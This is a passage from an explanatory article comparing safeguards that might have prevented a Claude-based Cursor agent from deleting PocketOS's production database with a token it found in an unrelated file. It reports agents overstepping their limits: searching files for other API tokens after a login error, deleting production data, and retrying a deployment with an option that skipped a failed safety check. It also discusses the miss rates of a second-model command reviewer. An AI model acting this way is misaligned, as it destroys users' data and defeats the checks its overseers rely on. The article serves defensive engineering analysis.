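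People are more willing to object to a plan. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented, though many probably just wanted something built differently. A team could ask for a plan before any work that involves the hosting company. But at PocketOS, the agent ran into the login problem partway through a task, so a plan approved at the start would probably not have included deleting anything.

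### Letting a second model approve commands

Both Anthropic and Cursor now use a second AI model to evaluate many of the actions that a person would otherwise have to approve. Anthropic's version receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. It also doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools. At PocketOS, it would have received a task in staging followed by a request to delete a volume, but not necessarily any record of where the agent had found the token or the identifier.

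Anthropic's March article had already described very similar behavior. In one case, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other API tokens. In others, agents mistook a shared resource for one used only in testing. The second model is supposed to block both behaviors. However, Claude Code lets the agent read and search files with its built-in tools without this check, so the model might not have blocked anything until the agent tried to send the request.

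The safeguard Anthropic adopted would probably have blocked the request. In tests on 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%. A stricter version missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, compared with 0.4% for the adopted version. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but misclassified something the user said as permission. In one case, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a project's history. Nobody at PocketOS is known to have said anything resembling permission to delete a disk, so this request would have been easier to judge than many of those.

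In the experiment with paid testers, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People refused only six of the commands it let through, so using both would have stopped 943, or just under 90%. A company would have had to put up with all the prompts to stop those six extra commands.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. Of those with the automatic check, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, though, so people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

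These results are for Claude Code, but PocketOS was using Claude through Cursor, which introduced its own automatic reviewer after the deletion. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that this reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Infrequent interruptions make the tool more pleasant to use, but they don't show that it is safe. Gomes and McPeak also tested the reviewer on invented cases, including some where agents touched production data, but they don't report how many it missed.

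At least one user has blamed the new mode for deleting a database. In *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, the user reports that Cursor kept switching from the allowlist to Auto-review and began running commands without approval. This is a single complaint about a bug, and it doesn't show which of Cursor's checks allowed the deletion.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This is sensible, but people can only follow the advice if they know that a change affects production. At PocketOS, someone following it might have let the agent work without review because the task was in staging.

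### Limiting what the token could do

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because a project token for managing production addresses could still have deleted the production volume. If staging and production shared the volume, even a staging token might have been able to delete it, unless Railway blocked such tokens from deleting a volume in use by production.

A token that could change web addresses and nothing else would have prevented the deletion. Large cloud providers such as Amazon let customers grant permission for individual operations. But somebody has to find out which permissions a job needs and update them when the job changes. A developer who keeps running into refused requests may eventually grant every permission to save time.

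An expiry date needs less planning. If the token had expired an hour after Crane created it, the agent could have used it only within that hour. Crane could have got the same protection by deleting the token once he had finished with it. But someone must then log in again for the next job. A script that runs every night can't do that, so it needs another stored credential to obtain new tokens, and an agent might find that credential instead.

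### Keeping the token away from the agent

PocketOS could have avoided the deletion, even with such a broad token, if the agent had been unable to read it. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that a compromised agent on a developer's computer can reach passwords there and use them to get into other systems. GitLab is mainly concerned with attacks, but PocketOS's agent used the token in much the same way without an attacker.

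Cursor users can keep files from its agent by listing them in `.cursorignore`. Crane didn't know how powerful his token was, so he had little reason to list the file that contained it. Cursor now lets users limit the agent to the project folder, which doesn't require knowing what a token can do. This limit would have worked at PocketOS if the token was outside the folder. Crane described the file as unrelated, which suggests that it was outside but doesn't establish it.

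A more thorough approach is to run the agent on a separate machine, or in a sealed-off part of the same one, with a copy of the code and no passwords for the production system. The agent can then search every file it has without finding anything that gives it access to production. But it also can't do useful work there, such as finding out why the system is slow. Anthropic describes this isolation as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new task that needs access has to be set up, and any network access weakens the barrier.

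As a compromise, the developer could keep the token in a password manager that requires a fingerprint to release it. The developer could still manage the web addresses, and the agent couldn't get the token by opening a file. This safeguard can fail if the developer unlocks the token for the agent's terminal and forgets about it.

### Separating staging from production

PocketOS already had separate staging and production environments, but its token covered both. Railway can also restrict an environment so that only administrators can see its settings, but this would not have helped if the token had administrator rights, as seems likely.

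Putting staging in a separate project with its own disks might have prevented the deletion, even with that token. If the cause was a shared volume identifier, a separate project would have given the staging disk its own identifier, and the same request would have destroyed only test data.

If the agent instead picked the wrong identifier from a list, separate projects would have helped less, because the token would still have worked on both. Separate accounts would have been safer, provided the developer's computer held no token for the production account. But PocketOS's token came from a job that probably involved production, so even with separate accounts, someone might well have left a production token on that computer.

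Separate staging and production systems create extra work because a team has to set up both and keep them alike. Otherwise, a change that works in staging may fail in production. Small companies have the least time for this, and they are also the most likely to have one person working on both systems from the same laptop.

### Confirmation through a second channel

The confirmation that Crane wanted might not have stopped the deletion, because nobody is at the keyboard when a program calls an API. If Railway's API had returned "are you sure?", the agent could have answered yes. Crane also suggested requiring the volume's name to be typed, but an agent can look up the name and enter it.

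The objection is valid for questions that the API sends back to the requester. But a service can also require something the agent doesn't have, or give it information that changes its decision.

One design splits the deletion into two requests. The first returns a list of what would be deleted and a single-use code, and the second deletes the data only if it includes that code. An agent can easily send both, but the list might show that the volume belongs to PocketOS's production database. If the agent did think it was working on a staging disk, the list could have corrected that mistake. The design would not have stopped an agent that ignored the list.

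Amazon and Google offer deletion protection for databases. The service rejects every request to delete the database until someone turns the protection off in a separate step. This adds almost no inconvenience for a database that nobody expects to delete. But an agent with a powerful enough token can turn the protection off too. Anthropic's March article describes an agent that tried to deploy some software, failed a safety check, and tried again with an option that skipped the check. The protection is reliable only if the permission to turn it off belongs to a token the agent can't reach.

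The design closest to what Crane asked for holds a deletion request until the owner logs in and approves it. The API replies that the deletion is pending and sends a message to the owner's phone. This answers the objection because no one has to be at the keyboard when the request is made. It would have stopped the PocketOS deletion unless the owner approved the request without reading it or made the same mistake as the agent. A message that named the production database would have made that mistake less likely.

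Automated systems that create and delete test disks all day would stall if someone had to approve every deletion by phone. A service could require approval only for disks that the customer has marked as important, but then somebody has to mark them. People also get tired of approval messages, although deleting a production database should be rare enough to get their attention. The agent must not be able to read the messages, so email is a poor choice if the agent has access to the inbox.

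### Making the deletion reversible

Soft delete would have avoided most of the harm, though it would not have prevented the deletion itself. Crane knew what had happened within ten minutes. If the API had offered the same 48-hour recovery window as the dashboard, he could probably have restored the volume himself that afternoon, and his customers would have had their bookings on Saturday morning. Soft delete works regardless of which approval mode Cursor was in, how the agent found the token or whether it confused one disk with another, as long as someone notices in time and the agent cannot erase the data immediately.

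Delaying permanent deletion means the hosting company has to store data that its customer no longer wants. A 48-hour window is also more useful for a live booking system, where people notice a lost database within minutes, than for an archive, which they might not miss until the following month. Keeping a deleted disk doesn't bring back rows deleted inside a database, like the tennis club's bookings.

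### Keeping a copy elsewhere

An independent backup protects against more kinds of accident. After the Friday deletion, PocketOS fell back on a copy that was three months old. If it had copied its database to another provider every night, it would have lost only the bookings made since Thursday night. Hourly copies would have reduced the loss to less than an hour's bookings. Either way, PocketOS could have started recovering without waiting for Railway.

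A backup is independent only if the credentials that can delete the original can't also delete the backup. In sungkhum's thread on Railway's forum, one customer responded to the PocketOS deletion by adding a backup tool to their project on top of Railway's own. This is a good precaution if the tool sends the copies to a separate account. If it stores them on another Railway volume, an agent with an account token could delete that volume too.

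Backups cost money to store, and somebody has to check that they still run and that the data can be restored. They also contain customers' personal details, so each one has to be protected too. But the expense and work are normal for a business that can't operate without its records.

### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Effect on this deletion | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code review before merging | None, because the agent proposed no code | Doesn't cover commands sent directly to a service |
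| Written rules for the model | PocketOS had them and they failed | The model may ignore or misapply them |
| Command approval by a person | Prevents it if a prompt appears and the person refuses | People tire of prompts or switch them off |
| Command approval by a second model | Probably prevents it | Misses some dangerous commands |
| Token for one environment | Probably none, if the token was for production | Allows every operation in that environment |
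| Token for web addresses only | Prevents it | Railway's dashboard didn't offer one |
| Short-lived token | Prevents it if the token has expired | Scripts need a stored way to renew it |
| Token out of the agent's reach | Prevents it | Someone may leave another token within reach |
| Staging in a separate project | Prevents it if the environments shared a volume identifier | A broad token still works on both |
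| Confirmation on the owner's phone | Prevents it if the owner reads the message and refuses | Slows automated work, and the owner may approve by reflex |
| Soft delete | Doesn't prevent it, but allows recovery the same day | The window closes, and it may not cover deleted rows |
| Recent backup held elsewhere | Doesn't prevent it, but limits the loss to data entered since the last copy | The copy may be old, untested or open to the same token |
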